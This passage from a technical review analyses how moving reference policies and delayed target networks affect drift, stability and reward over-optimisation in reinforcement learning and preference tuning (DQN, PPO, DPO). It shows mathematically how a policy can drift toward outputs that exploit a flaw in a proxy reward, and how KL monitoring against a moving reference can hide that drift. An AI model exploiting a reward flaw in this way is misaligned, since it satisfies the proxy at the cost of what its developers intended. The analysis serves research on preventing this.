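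These predictions assume a fixed reward. If developers retrain the reward model between rounds, the exponent becomes the sum of the successive rewards, so a flaw present in only one round contributes only once. The predictions also don't cover rewards that change with the policy, such as a score for how often a response beats the policy's own responses.

### Soft updates slow the drift

Zhu and colleagues discuss soft updates only in words. They say that a moving average of the weights does not follow the multiplicative formula exactly, but they expect it to slow the tilt's growth without stopping it. An exact formula is easy to derive if the average is over log-probabilities instead of weights.

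Let the live policy reach its optimum against the current reference, and then move the reference's log-probabilities a fraction τ of the way towards it:

$$\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \;\leftarrow\; (1-\tau)\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} + \tau \log \pi + \text{const}$$

The two differ by r/β, apart from a constant, so each update adds τr/β to the reference. After t updates the live policy is

$$\pi_t \;\propto\; \pi_0 \exp\!\left(\frac{(1+\tau t)\, r}{\beta}\right)$$

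This is the formula for resets with k replaced by 1 + τt. At τ = 0.1, C overtakes A after 54 updates and reaches 97% after 90. With a smaller τ, the same path takes more updates.

In practice, soft updates average weights. This is equivalent to averaging log-probabilities, up to normalisation, if the log-probabilities are linear in the weights, and roughly equivalent if the live model and the reference are close enough for a linear approximation. Averaging ordinary probabilities changes the reference's path but still doesn't stop it from concentrating on the top-scoring outputs. Each update multiplies an output's reference probability by 1 − τ + τe^{r/β}/Z, which is larger for outputs with a higher reward.

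### Stability and speed during training

When the reference moves at every training step, the live policy has no time to reach an optimum. Zhang and Ba analyse this case by following the lag δ, the difference between the live weights and the reference weights. For small lags the KL divergence is approximately ½δᵀFδ. Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights alter the output probabilities. Along an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue λ, the lag changes as

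$$\delta_{t+1} = (1 - \tau - a\beta\lambda)\,\delta_t + a g$$

where a is the step size and g is the gradient of the expected reward in that direction. At each step the reference closes a fraction τ of the gap, the penalty removes a further aβλ of it, and the reward adds ag.

The lag settles down if the factor in front of δ lies between −1 and 1 for every eigenvalue. With λ as the largest one, this requires

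$$a\beta\lambda < 2 - \tau$$

Between 1 − τ and 2 − τ, the lag along the steepest direction overshoots and changes sign at each step as it shrinks. Above 2 − τ, the oscillations grow. The limit for a fixed reference is 2, so moving the reference makes the condition slightly stricter. A target network can improve stability, as it does on Baird's problem, but Zhang and Ba's model has no bootstrapped targets to stabilise. Its reward gradient is constant, and the instability comes from a penalty that overcorrects.

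The condition is hard to apply numerically. Zhang and Ba point out that the mean squared length of the log-probability gradient gives an upper bound on λ. But their experiments used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each weight's gradient, and moved the reference only every ten steps. With plain gradient steps, their learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and β of 0.001 would put the threshold for λ above a billion.

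If training is stable and the gradient changes slowly, the lag approaches

$$\delta_* = \frac{a g}{\tau + a\beta\lambda}$$

Zhang and Ba use this formula to calculate the KL divergence between the live model and its reference. The speed of drift follows in one more step, which their analysis leaves out. The reference moves by τδ at each step, and once the lag is constant the live weights must move at the same speed:

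$$v = \tau\,\delta_* = \frac{a g\,\tau}{\tau + a\beta\lambda}$$

Without a penalty the speed would be ag. The penalty reduces it by the factor τ/(τ + aβλ), which is zero only if τ = 0, that is, if the reference is fixed. For aβλ = 0.01, the formulas give:

| τ | Speed, as a share of the unpenalised speed | KL between live model and reference, as a share of its value for a fixed reference |
|---|---|---|
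| 0 (fixed) | 0% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 9% | 83% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.8% |

Updating the reference faster therefore shrinks the penalty and speeds up the drift. Anyone who monitors only the KL from the current reference would think the run with τ = 0.1 is the most cautious of the four, or at least of the three that keep moving.

Hard updates behave similarly. In the K steps after a reset, the lag grows to a fraction 1 − (1 − aβλ)^K of g/(βλ). For K = 200 and aβλ = 0.01, the policy moves at 43% of its unpenalised speed on average, compared with 50% for a soft update with roughly the same average lag (τ = 0.01).

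The penalty slows movement most in directions where λ is large, meaning that a small change in the weights has a large effect on the outputs. The speed there is close to τg/(βλ), so in 1/τ steps the model travels as far as it could in total with a fixed reference, consistent with the 1 + τt rule. Where λ is small, the weights move at nearly full speed.

The constant speed depends on Zhang and Ba's assumption that the gradient and the Fisher matrix barely change over the period studied. Over a long run they do change, and the gradient shrinks as the policy runs out of better-scoring outputs to move towards. But where training can come to rest does not depend on this assumption. With any soft update, the reference stops moving only when it equals the live model. The KL divergence and its gradient are then zero, so for training to rest there, the reward gradient must be zero too. Every resting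 point of training with a moving reference is therefore a stationary point of the proxy reward without the penalty, whatever the values of β and τ.

A target network's delay drops out of the solution in the same way and leaves the Bellman equation, but a moving reference policy leaves the proxy reward without a penalty.

A stationary point isn't necessarily the global maximum that the exact recursion approaches. A neural network can get stuck at a local optimum, and a policy that has stopped sampling C has almost no gradient towards C. Training can also end long before it reaches any stationary point. A particular model may stay close to its starting point for these reasons, but the moving penalty doesn't cause them.

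### What does bound the drift

To set a limit on the distance, something in the training has to keep referring to the initial model. One way is to mix a share ρ of the initial model's log-probabilities into each new reference:

$$\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} = (1-\rho)\log \pi_{k-1} + \rho \log \pi_0 + \text{const}$$

The effect follows from the recursion for resets. Write the policy after k rounds as π₀ exp(n_k r/β), where n_k counts the accumulated rounds. Mixing keeps a share 1 − ρ of the accumulated tilt, and the next round adds one more unit:

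$$n_k = (1-\rho)\,n_{k-1} + 1, \qquad n_k \to \frac{1}{\rho}$$

The policy therefore converges to π₀ exp(r/(βρ)), which is the optimum for a fixed reference with penalty strength βρ. With ρ = 0.25 in the example, the limit equals the policy after four ordinary rounds, and C stays near 8%. With ρ = 0.1, it equals the policy after ten rounds, and C reaches 97%. C stays below A only if ρ is above 0.156.

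The result depends heavily on how the two models are mixed. If each reference is instead an ordinary weighted average of their probabilities, with 25% from the initial model, C ends up at 88%. The initial model's share keeps A's reference probability at 15% or more, but it does little to reduce C, which keeps 75% of its previous probability and is then multiplied by e³ before normalisation. Averaging log-probabilities reduces C much more because C's initial log-probability is so low.

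Another way is to keep two penalties, one for leaving the moving reference and one for leaving the initial model:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta_{\mathrm{m}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \beta_{\mathrm{f}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

When the live policy and the moving reference coincide, the moving penalty is zero, leaving the ordinary objective with a fixed reference and penalty strength β_f. The limit is π₀ exp(r/β_f). The moving penalty affects how many rounds the policy needs to reach this limit but doesn't change the limit itself. This scheme is mathematically equivalent to mixing log-probabilities with β = β_m + β_f and ρ = β_f/(β_m + β_f).

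Zhu and colleagues use such a pair of penalties to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator. The fixed penalty pulls the model towards the pretrained model run with guidance, a sampling technique that makes images follow the prompt more closely. They scale this penalty by the reward, so it constrains high-scoring images more than low-scoring ones. In their tests, a larger fixed penalty slowed learning but typically produced better-looking images. When the moving reference changed quickly, the KL divergence from the pretrained model became large and unstable in a task that rewarded legible text, and the images degenerated into plain text on flat backgrounds.

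The idealised theory does not predict that failure, because in it the moving reference affects only the speed. Zhu and colleagues suggest an explanation specific to methods like theirs, which train the log-ratio between the live model and the reference to match the reward. If the reference follows the live model too closely, the log-ratio shrinks towards zero and the training signal becomes unreliable. They therefore generate samples from a separate, faster-moving copy and keep the reference slow.

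If a pull-back leads to the same limit as a fixed reference with a weaker penalty, any advantage of moving the reference has to come from the path that training takes. In the experiments of *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the gold reward does differ between runs that are equivalent under the β/k rule.

### Mirror descent and the averaging of errors

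One advantage of moving the reference has been proved in a neighbouring field. Mirror descent is an optimisation method that improves a solution in small steps, each of which maximises a local approximation of the objective minus a penalty on the distance from the current solution. When the solution is a probability distribution and the distance is KL divergence, a step multiplies each probability by an exponential factor. A round of tuning followed by a reset of the reference is exactly such a step, with step size 1/β. The penalty keeps each step small enough to be reliable, and the method is meant to continue until it reaches the maximum, so from this point of view drift towards the highest proxy reward is the intended behaviour.

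Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, study the same update in value iteration. In each iteration the agent makes a new, imperfect estimate q_j of the action values and updates its policy with a penalty for leaving the previous policy. The successive factors multiply, so after k iterations

$$\pi_k \;\propto\; \pi_0 \exp\!\left(\frac{q_0 + q_1 + \dots + q_{k-1}}{\beta}\right) = \pi_0 \exp\!\left(\frac{\bar q}{\beta/k}\right)$$

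where q̄ is the average of all the estimates so far. This is the β/k rule with an average in place of a fixed reward. With a fixed reference policy, by contrast, the exponent would contain only the latest estimate, together with whatever error it happens to have.

Averaging lets independent errors partly cancel. If each estimate has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the sum of k estimates under a moving reference has an error of σ√k. A fixed reference with penalty β/k multiplies a single estimate by k, so its error is kσ. After 16 iterations, the moving reference has a quarter of the noise for the same amount of tilt.

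Vieillard and colleagues turn this into a performance guarantee. In ordinary approximate value iteration, errors accumulate across iterations, whereas their bound depends on the average of the errors. *Geometric Value Iteration* (2021) restates the theorem and adds that the bound uses the size of this average, so positive and negative errors can offset each other. The original proof covers one Bellman update per iteration, and extending it to several was still an open problem at the time. If the errors are independent and centred on zero, the method converges. Standard approximate dynamic programming does not guarantee this, as NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020) of Vieillard and colleagues' paper notes. The bound also grows linearly with the horizon 1/(1 − γ), while earlier bounds grew with its square. At γ = 0.99, that is a factor of 100 instead of 10,000.

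Many algorithms of this type add a bonus for entropy, the randomness of the policy. Apart from a constant, this bonus equals a KL penalty for leaving the uniform policy, so it acts as a pull-back toward the uniform policy instead of the initial model. *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2022) expresses the balance as α, the KL weight divided by the sum of the KL and entropy weights, which corresponds to 1 − ρ. The error after K iterations shrinks like 1/K with KL alone (α = 1) and, as long as α is at least γ, like α^K with an entropy bonus.

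Convergence is faster, but averaging removes less noise. Estimates from j iterations ago now have weight α^j, so the policy averages over roughly the last 1/(1 − α) estimates instead of all of them. Pulling the policy back towards the initial model has the same effect. With ρ = 0.25, the average covers about four rounds, which limits both the drift and how much noise averaging can remove.

Errors in deep reinforcement learning are correlated, because each iteration usually starts from the previous network and reuses much of the same data. *StaQ* (2025) tests whether these errors still cancel, using simple environments where the exact action values can be computed. It trains each new estimate for 5,000 gradient steps on targets from the previous one. As the iterations went on, the weighted average of recent errors fell below the latest error, so some cancellation survives the correlation,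 at least in small problems. Vieillard and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions fail for neural networks, and support their theory with experiments.

For preference tuning, the benefit depends on which errors change between rounds. A moving reference can average out noise from the random choice of prompts and responses, or from a language model judge that scores inconsistently. A flaw in a frozen reward model is the same in every round, so averaging does not remove it. In the three-output example, C scores 1.5 each time, so the average of ten scores is still 1.5.

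## Experiments on delayed copies in deep reinforcement learning

Most convergence proofs for target networks cover only tables and linear models, so researchers have to test by experiment whether a deep network needs a delayed copy. They have run such experiments for more than ten years, mostly on video games and simulated robots.

### Separating the target network from replay

DQN changed Q-learning in two ways at once. Besides the target network, it introduced experience replay to Atari: the agent stores its past transitions and trains on random samples of them, where plain Q-learning uses only the latest one. To separate the two contributions, Mnih and colleagues trained agents on five games with every combination of the two. Each agent trained for 10 million frames, a fifth of the length of their main runs, at three learning rates. Parr (2025), in *DQN and Atari Games*, lists the scores:

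| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Replay made the larger difference. Adding it to an agent that already had a target network multiplied the score by about 5.5 (the geometric mean over the five games), while adding a target network to an agent with replay multiplied it by about 1.7. The benefit of adding the target network varied widely, from a factor of 1.21 in Enduro to 3.5 in Seaquest. Seaquest is also the only game in which the target network alone beat replay alone.

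Mnih and colleagues recorded the best evaluation from each run, so an agent whose performance peaked and then collapsed was still credited with its peak score. The scores therefore show how much the agents learned in 10 million frames, but little about whether training was stable.

### How often value estimates diverge

The value estimates are a more direct sign of instability. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games. They ran 336 combinations of settings three times on each game, for about 57,000 runs. Because they clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 and set γ = 0.99, no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in absolute value. They called it soft divergence when an estimate exceeded that bound.

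No run diverged without limit. Estimates often rose above a million early in training but typically fell back below 100 later. van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this pattern in the w and 2w example by adding a second learnable weight u, so that the two states have values w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). When both states are updated equally often, the one-weight version diverges. In the two-weight version, the values first grow as if diverging, then converge to zero.

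To build a Q-learning target, an agent has to choose the best next action and then put a value on it. Either the live network or the delayed copy can do each job, which gives four versions:

| Network that chooses the action | Network that values it | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Live | Live (plain Q-learning) | 61% |
| Delayed | Live | 33% |
| Delayed | Delayed (DQN) | 14% |
| Live | Delayed (double Q-learning) | 10% |

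Valuing the action with the delayed copy cut the rate from 61% to 10% when the live network chose the action, and from 33% to 14% when the copy chose it. Using different networks to choose and value the action also helped, for a different reason. The maximum of several noisy estimates is too high on average. If two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is off by +1 or −1 with equal chance, the higher of the two estimates averages 0.5. A second network with somewhat different errors will not overvalue the chosen action as much. Some of the apparent benefit of delay may therefore come from correcting this bias.

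The parts of the deadly triad still mattered with a target network. Making replay favour transitions with large errors takes the data further from on-policy, and the strongest version of this setting raised the rate of soft divergence for double Q-learning from 2% to 23%. Less bootstrapping had the opposite effect. A target can add up the real rewards from n steps before it uses an estimate, which is then multiplied by γⁿ (0.90 for n = 10). Going from one step to ten lowered the rate for plain Q-learning from 94% to 21%.

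van Hasselt and colleagues expected larger networks to be more stable, but under plain Q-learning the rate of instability was 67% for larger networks and 53% for small ones. Under double Q-learning, which uses a target network, the rate stayed near 10% at every size. These results do not contradict the theorem of Che and colleagues on over-parameterised models, which also requires a target network.

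Runs with soft divergence tended to play badly. Some plain Q-learning runs still played reasonably well with value estimates around 1,000, probably because the inflation left the ranking of the actions roughly intact. The best-scoring of the 336 configurations had no target network. It combined plain Q-learning targets with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform replay. Coming first among so many configurations is weak evidence that it is better than the runner-up, but its score shows that an agent can do well on Atari without a delayed copy if it bootstraps less.

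### The cost of the delay

A delay slows learning because new value estimates reach the targets late. With one-step targets and hard updates, the effect of a reward on value estimates spreads back by one state per overwrite, unless the network generalises it to earlier states. Reaching a state 50 steps before the reward then takes 50 overwrites, or 5,000 training steps at K = 100 and 500,000 at K = 10,000. With ten-step returns, five overwrites are enough.

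In *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026) measured how much delayed copying hurts learning on four MinAtar games, which are simplified versions of Atari games. Their score is the area under the learning curve, scaled so that 0 means random play throughout and 1 means peak performance from the start. Lengthening the copying interval K from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered DQN's mean score from 0.292 to 0.226.

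The best delay varies from task to task. *Deep Q-Learning with Gradient Target Tracking* (Lee, Park and Lee, 2025) compared K = 1, 10, 100, 200 and 500 on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and found that learning was best at K = 10. Asadi and colleagues found that K made almost no difference in Rainbow, a descendant of DQN that combines several improvements. In Rainbow, soft updates with τ = 0.005 also did about as well as hard updates with K = 2,000, although the average lag is about 200 steps for the soft updates and 1,000 for the hard ones. Rainbow's three-step returns may be one reason it tolerates such different delays.

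### Learning without a target network

If training can be made stable in some other way, dropping the target network should speed it up. One approach changes the maximum in the Bellman equation. DeepMellow, which Kim and colleagues published in 2019, replaces it with a smoother function called mellowmax:

$$\mathrm{mm}_\omega(q_1,\dots,q_n) = \frac{1}{\omega}\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\omega q_i}\right)$$

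DeepMellow replaces the maximum in the Q-learning target with mellowmax, which gives a value between the average of the action values and their maximum. A larger ω brings this value closer to the maximum. For two actions with values 0 and 1, it is 0.62 at ω = 1 and 0.93 at ω = 10. One action with an overestimated value therefore raises the target less than it would with the maximum. According to Kim and colleagues, DeepMellow learns faster without a target network.

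A second approach limits the side effects of each update. In the one-weight example, the side effect is that raising A's value by 1 also raises B's by 2. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, approximate a deep Q-learning step to first order to find when it shrinks the largest error. Their resulting algorithm used one Q-network, with no target network or adaptive optimiser. It trained stably on simulated robots and performed near or above the best methods of the time.

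Several recent methods rely on normalisation, which keeps the values inside the network on a steady scale. CrossQ, by Bhatt and colleagues, removes the target network from a continuous-control algorithm and uses batch normalisation, which rescales each feature by its mean and spread over the training batch. CrossQ passes current and next states through the network in a single batch, so the same statistics apply to an estimate and its target. PQN, introduced by Gallici and colleagues in 2024, drops both replay and the target network. It normalises within each layer and learns from on-policy data that many copies of the game produce in parallel. Gallici and colleagues report training up to 50 times faster than DQN with no loss of sample efficiency.

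In *Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers*, Vasan, Elsayed and colleagues (2024) present Action Value Gradient (AVG), a method that learns from each transition once and then discards it, so that it can run on a robot with little memory. To test whether a delayed copy would help, they added a soft-updated target network to AVG and varied τ from 0, where the copy never moves, to 1, where it is identical to the live network. No value of τ did better than AVG without a target network, and only large values came close.

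AVG learns on-policy, and Lee and He's theorem gives a reason to expect that a target network adds little stability there, because plain TD with linear features already converges on such data. The delay still slows learning. On-policy data alone did not keep AVG stable, however. On a simulated humanoid, the training targets can range from −20 to 8,000, and AVG became unstable without its three normalisation steps, which rescale the observations, the features in the network's last hidden layer and the TD errors. Normalisation cannot always replace a large store of data. When Vasan and colleagues added the same steps to SAC, a standard actor-critic method, with its memory cut to a single transition, it still failed or diverged on some tasks.

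AVG needs more experience than methods with replay, and Vasan and colleagues found it sensitive to its settings, so the sweep does not settle the question for agents that reuse old data. Some recent agents still depend heavily on a delayed copy. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an Atari ablation that removes the target encoder, a delayed copy of the network that turns observations into features. The score fell from 25 to 1 in Breakout and from 1,480 to 690 in Enduro, but it hardly changed in Asterix.

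Piché and colleagues proposed replacing the target network with a penalty, but the penalty still needs a delayed copy. The live network computes its own targets, and the penalty keeps the network's outputs close to those of a periodic snapshot. Among value-learning methods, this is the closest to preference tuning with reference resets, although the Bellman equation still defines a solution for it to converge to.

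### Learned targets and aligned targets

Other researchers keep the target network but change how it moves. Asadi and colleagues fit it to the live network's outputs by gradient descent. Their method beat Rainbow on 55 Atari games, with five runs each, when compared at the same amount of game data and at the same number of gradient steps. The target network took about a tenth as many gradient steps as the live one. With far fewer steps it hardly followed the live network, and with far more the performance dropped again. Both networks also ended up with smaller weights than in Rainbow, so the improvement may come partly from a regularising effect of the extra gradient descent, as Asadi and colleagues suggest.

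The two methods of Lee and colleagues also use gradient descent. In the first, each update moves the target network's outputs a small step towards the live network's. In the second, each network trains on Bellman targets from the other, and a penalty discourages differences between their outputs. On small control tasks, the methods performed about as well as DQN: slightly worse on CartPole, similarly on Acrobot and better on Pendulum. They were slightly less sensitive to tuning and learned faster early on, but later their performance often dropped suddenly, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the target overshooting.

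Pleiss and colleagues leave the target network alone and change which transitions the agent learns from. They compute two errors for each transition, one using the live network's target and one using the delayed target. Suppose the current estimate is 5:

| Live target | Delayed target | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.25 |

In the first row, both targets would raise the estimate, and the delayed target would raise it less, so the whole step is consistent with the live target. In the second, the delayed target overshoots the live one. In the third, the two targets would move the estimate in opposite directions, and the agent would probably have to reverse the update after the next overwrite. The method draws twice as many transitions as it needs and trains on the half whose targets are better aligned.

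On ten Atari games, the median gain in peak score was 38%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 99%. Doubling the batch without selecting transitions did not produce this improvement, so the gain did not come from extra data. Training on the worst-aligned half lowered the MinAtar score by 72%. Selection also removed most of the loss in score caused by a long delay. With selection, raising K from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered the MinAtar score only from 0.420 to 0.411.

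The method works because the live network is a good approximation of the next target network. In about 98% of snapshots taken between overwrites, the live network was closer to the next target network than the current target network was. Ignoring an old target network's outdated estimates helps, but people keep an old reference policy precisely because it differs from the live model. A method that favoured examples on which the live model and the reference agree would therefore lose some of the restraint that the reference provides.

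### Delayed copies of policies

In some algorithms the delayed copy is a policy, and the live policy pays for moving away from it. Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO), which Abdolmaleki and colleagues published in 2018, keeps delayed copies of both the action values and the policy. It first computes an improved policy from the delayed one, π_k:

$$q(a|s) \;\propto\; \pi_k(a|s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\eta}\right)$$

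MPO then trains the live policy to imitate q, while also limiting how far the live policy may move from π_k. After a fixed number of steps, it copies the live weights into the delayed policy and repeats the process. This is the recursion for reference resets, except that MPO re-estimates Q as the policy improves and adjusts η to keep the KL divergence between q and π_k within a set limit ε.

A limit on every round still permits a great deal of drift. Suppose a robot's policy draws a motor command from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A KL divergence of ε allows the mean to move by σ√(2ε). If k rounds all push in the same direction, the mean moves k times as far, and the KL divergence from the first policy is

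$$\frac{\left(k\,\sigma\sqrt{2\varepsilon}\right)^2}{2\sigma^2} = k^2\varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.01, a hundred rounds can take the policy to a KL divergence of 100 from its starting point, though no round exceeded 0.01.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Parr describes as the most popular method as of autumn 2025, collects a batch of data with the current policy and then takes several gradient steps on it. The policy that collected the data has two jobs during those steps. It supplies the correction for learning from another policy's data, and it is the centre of the limit on how far the live policy may move. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman separated the two jobs in 2021. In the version with a KL penalty, their objective is

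$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{behav}}(a|s)}\,A(s,a)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\right)$$

Here π_behav is the policy that generated the data, A is how much better the action was than the policy's average, and π_prox is the policy the penalty is centred on. The correction is valid only with π_behav, but π_prox can be any recent policy.

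They tested separating the policy that collected the data from the policy used in the penalty. They did this on Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, by training on deliberately old data. Ordinary PPO did worse because it kept pulling the current policy back towards the outdated one that had collected the data. Penalising distance from a recent policy instead made much better use of the same data. The age of the data therefore mattered less than the age of the policy used in the penalty.

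Hilton and colleagues' algorithm, PPO-EWMA, uses an exponential moving average of the live weights as π_prox. Ordinary PPO takes a new snapshot each time it collects data, so smaller batches make the snapshot more recent and let the policy move further over a given amount of data. Adjusting τ in the moving average can compensate for this. Under Busbridge and colleagues' scaling rule, τ = 0.1 becomes τ = 1 − 0.9^{1/4}, about 0.026, when each step processes a quarter as much data. Hilton and colleagues found that with adjustments of this kind, changing the batch size had little effect on learning.

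PPO-EWMA is good evidence that a moving average of a policy can control the size of steps, but not that it can replace the reference policy in preference tuning. Developers who tune a language model with PPO normally use a recent policy to limit each step and the frozen initial model to limit how far the model moves overall. These correspond to the moving and the fixed penalty in the two-penalty scheme. If developers also let the reference move, both limits are measured from recent policies, and the objective no longer contains the initial model.

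### True scores and flawed rewards

Game-playing agents usually start from random weights, so there is no reason to keep them near their initial policy. A run that ends far from that policy and scores highly is a success. Experiments on games can therefore show whether a delayed copy keeps training stable and how much it slows training, but not whether it restrains a policy that exploits a flaw in its reward.

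Soft divergence has a different cause from over-optimisation, though the two may look alike because in both cases a number rises while real performance is poor. In van Hasselt and colleagues' experiment, the rewards were correct and only the estimates were wrong. Each target includes at least one real reward, so further play can correct an inflated estimate, and most of the estimates did come back down, whereas more training does not correct a flaw in a frozen reward model.

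Reward clipping is the closest thing in these Atari experiments to a proxy reward. The agent trains on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, so a 10-point prize and a 1,000-point prize earn it the same reward, but researchers evaluate it by the full game score. Clipping could in principle lead an agent to collect many small prizes and ignore a large one. The ablations compare final scores and value estimates, but they do not test whether a slower copy makes that behaviour more or less likely.

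## Experiments that move the reference in offline preference tuning

Offline tuning trains a language model on a fixed set of preference pairs. The model generates no responses during training, so it gets no feedback on responses outside the data, even when training makes them more likely. DPO is the best-known offline method, and most offline experiments with a moving reference build on it.

### How DPO can make preferred answers less likely

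The DPO loss depends only on how much more likely the chosen response has become relative to the rejected one, so it can fall while both become less likely. Suppose both start at a log-probability of −50, and training lowers the chosen response to −60 and the rejected one to −80. The loss falls because the chosen response's log-probability is now 20 higher than the rejected one's, but the model has become about 22,000 times less likely to produce the chosen response. The lost probability goes to other responses, including some that no labeller has compared.

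Gorbatovski and colleagues note that the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses usually fall in practice, and they link this to over-optimisation. They fall partly because log(π/π_ref), averaged over the reference model's own responses, equals −KL(π_ref‖π), which becomes more negative as the model moves away from the reference. Developers often fine-tune the initial model on the chosen responses, so these responses resemble its own output and their probability tends to fall with the average. But the probabilities of the particular responses in the data don't have to fall, since the model could raise them and lower those of other responses.

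### Trust-region DPO

Trust-region DPO is ordinary DPO with soft or hard updates of the reference. Gorbatovski and colleagues apply the same updates to two related methods, IPO and KTO. IPO replaces the DPO loss with a squared error, which is smallest when the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one is exactly 1/(2β) higher than under the reference. KTO scores responses one at a time and can weight good and bad ones differently.

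The argument for moving the reference is based on the shape of the DPO loss. For a pair with margin m, the slope of the loss is proportional to σ(−m) and its curvature to σ(m)σ(−m). These are 0.5 and 0.25 at m = 0, and both are about 0.018 at m = 4, where the loss is nearly flat. The hypothesis is that a run that starts by lowering the probabilities of both responses reaches this flat region and cannot recover. Resetting the reference to the current policy returns every margin to zero, which restores the slope and the curvature.

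This could explain why a stalled run starts moving again, but not why it should move in a better direction. The gradient for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\nabla_\theta\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l|x)\right]$$

and the reference affects only the weight σ(−m). A larger weight pushes the two responses apart faster, and could lower both again. IPO doesn't fit the argument well either. Its loss is a parabola in the margin, so the main part of its curvature never fades, yet moving the reference helped IPO more than DPO in one of the main experiments. What a reset changes in IPO is the target. Each round asks for another 1/(2β), so after k completed rounds the chosen response has gained k/(2β).

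Gorbatovski and colleagues also tried the method on a toy problem, in which a tiny recurrent network picks one of three actions at each step. They trained it on three action sequences and then on a single preference pair made from two of them, with 100 random seeds. Under DPO and IPO, part of the probability moved to sequences outside the pair. With a moving reference (τ = 0.6 or K = 8), those sequences became less likely and the preferred one more likely. This shift outside the pair never occurred under KTO, so the toy results cannot explain why a moving reference helped KTO elsewhere. The toy problem also contains no flawed preference for training to exploit. Putting all the probability on the preferred sequence counts as success, and repeated resets should produce that result.

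### What τ = 0.6 does at every step

Suppose training raises the log-odds of a pair, log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), by d at every step. After each step the reference closes 60% of the gap between its log-odds and the live model's. The gap g that remains settles where g = 0.4(g + d), which gives g = 0.67d. For any τ it is d(1 − τ)/τ, and the pair's weight in the gradient is σ(−βg). With β = 0.05 and d = 0.1:

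| Reference | Gap in log-odds | Weight of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, after 1,000 steps | 100 | 0.007 |
| K = 512, just before a reset | 51 | 0.07 |
| K = 32, just before a reset | 3.1 | 0.46 |
| τ = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.49 |
| τ = 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.499 |

With a fixed reference, the shrinking weight would in practice slow the growth of the log-odds well before they reached 100. At τ = 0.6 the reference barely affects the calculation, so training pushes the two responses apart equally hard however far apart they already are. Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted the weight during training and found that a larger τ and a smaller K do raise it. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-DPO* that frequent updates also make the weights of different pairs more similar.

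Keeping a pair's gradient weight from fading can be useful, because DPO can leave many pairs ranked wrongly. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) measured how often a model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. For a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, the figure rose from 43.5% before DPO to only 49.5% after DPO with β = 0.1. The weight fades once the model has improved enough on the reference, even if it still ranks the pair wrongly. If a pair starts at log-odds of −60 and training brings it to −30, the margin at β = 0.1 is already 3 and the weight is below 0.05, although the model still strongly prefers the wrong answer. A reference that follows the live model keeps the weight from fading on such pairs, but also on pairs that the model ranked correctly long ago.

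The calculation also implies that β hardly matters at τ = 0.6, because it becomes a constant factor in the gradient, which the Adam optimiser largely cancels. In the experiments, however, smaller values of β gave less varied responses, so the constant-push picture is incomplete.

### Results on dialogue and summarisation

Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned Pythia models of three sizes on two sets of human preferences: Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR). GPT-4 then compared their responses to 500 test prompts with those of models tuned by ordinary DPO. With β = 0.05, trust-region DPO scored as follows:

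| Model size | Update | Dialogue: win / tie / loss (%) | Summaries: win / tie / loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8B | τ = 0.6 | 42.4 / 25.2 / 32.4 | 46.4 / 11.8 / 41.8 |
| 2.8B | K = 512 | 39.8 / 23.4 / 36.8 | 47.4 / 10.6 / 42.0 |
| 6.9B | τ = 0.6 | 35.0 / 24.4 / 40.6 | 40.0 / 12.2 / 47.8 |
| 6.9B | K = 512 | 39.6 / 23.0 / 37.4 | 49.4 / 9.6 / 41.0 |
| 12B | τ = 0.6 | 40.0 / 24.0 / 36.0 | 43.8 / 11.2 / 45.0 |
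| 12B | K = 512 | 39.4 / 26.4 / 34.2 | 42.0 / 12.4 / 45.6 |

Updating the reference model won eight of the twelve comparisons, losing both soft-update comparisons at 6.9B and both summarisation comparisons at 12B. With IPO and KTO included, hard updates won 15 of 18 comparisons and soft updates won 10 of 18.

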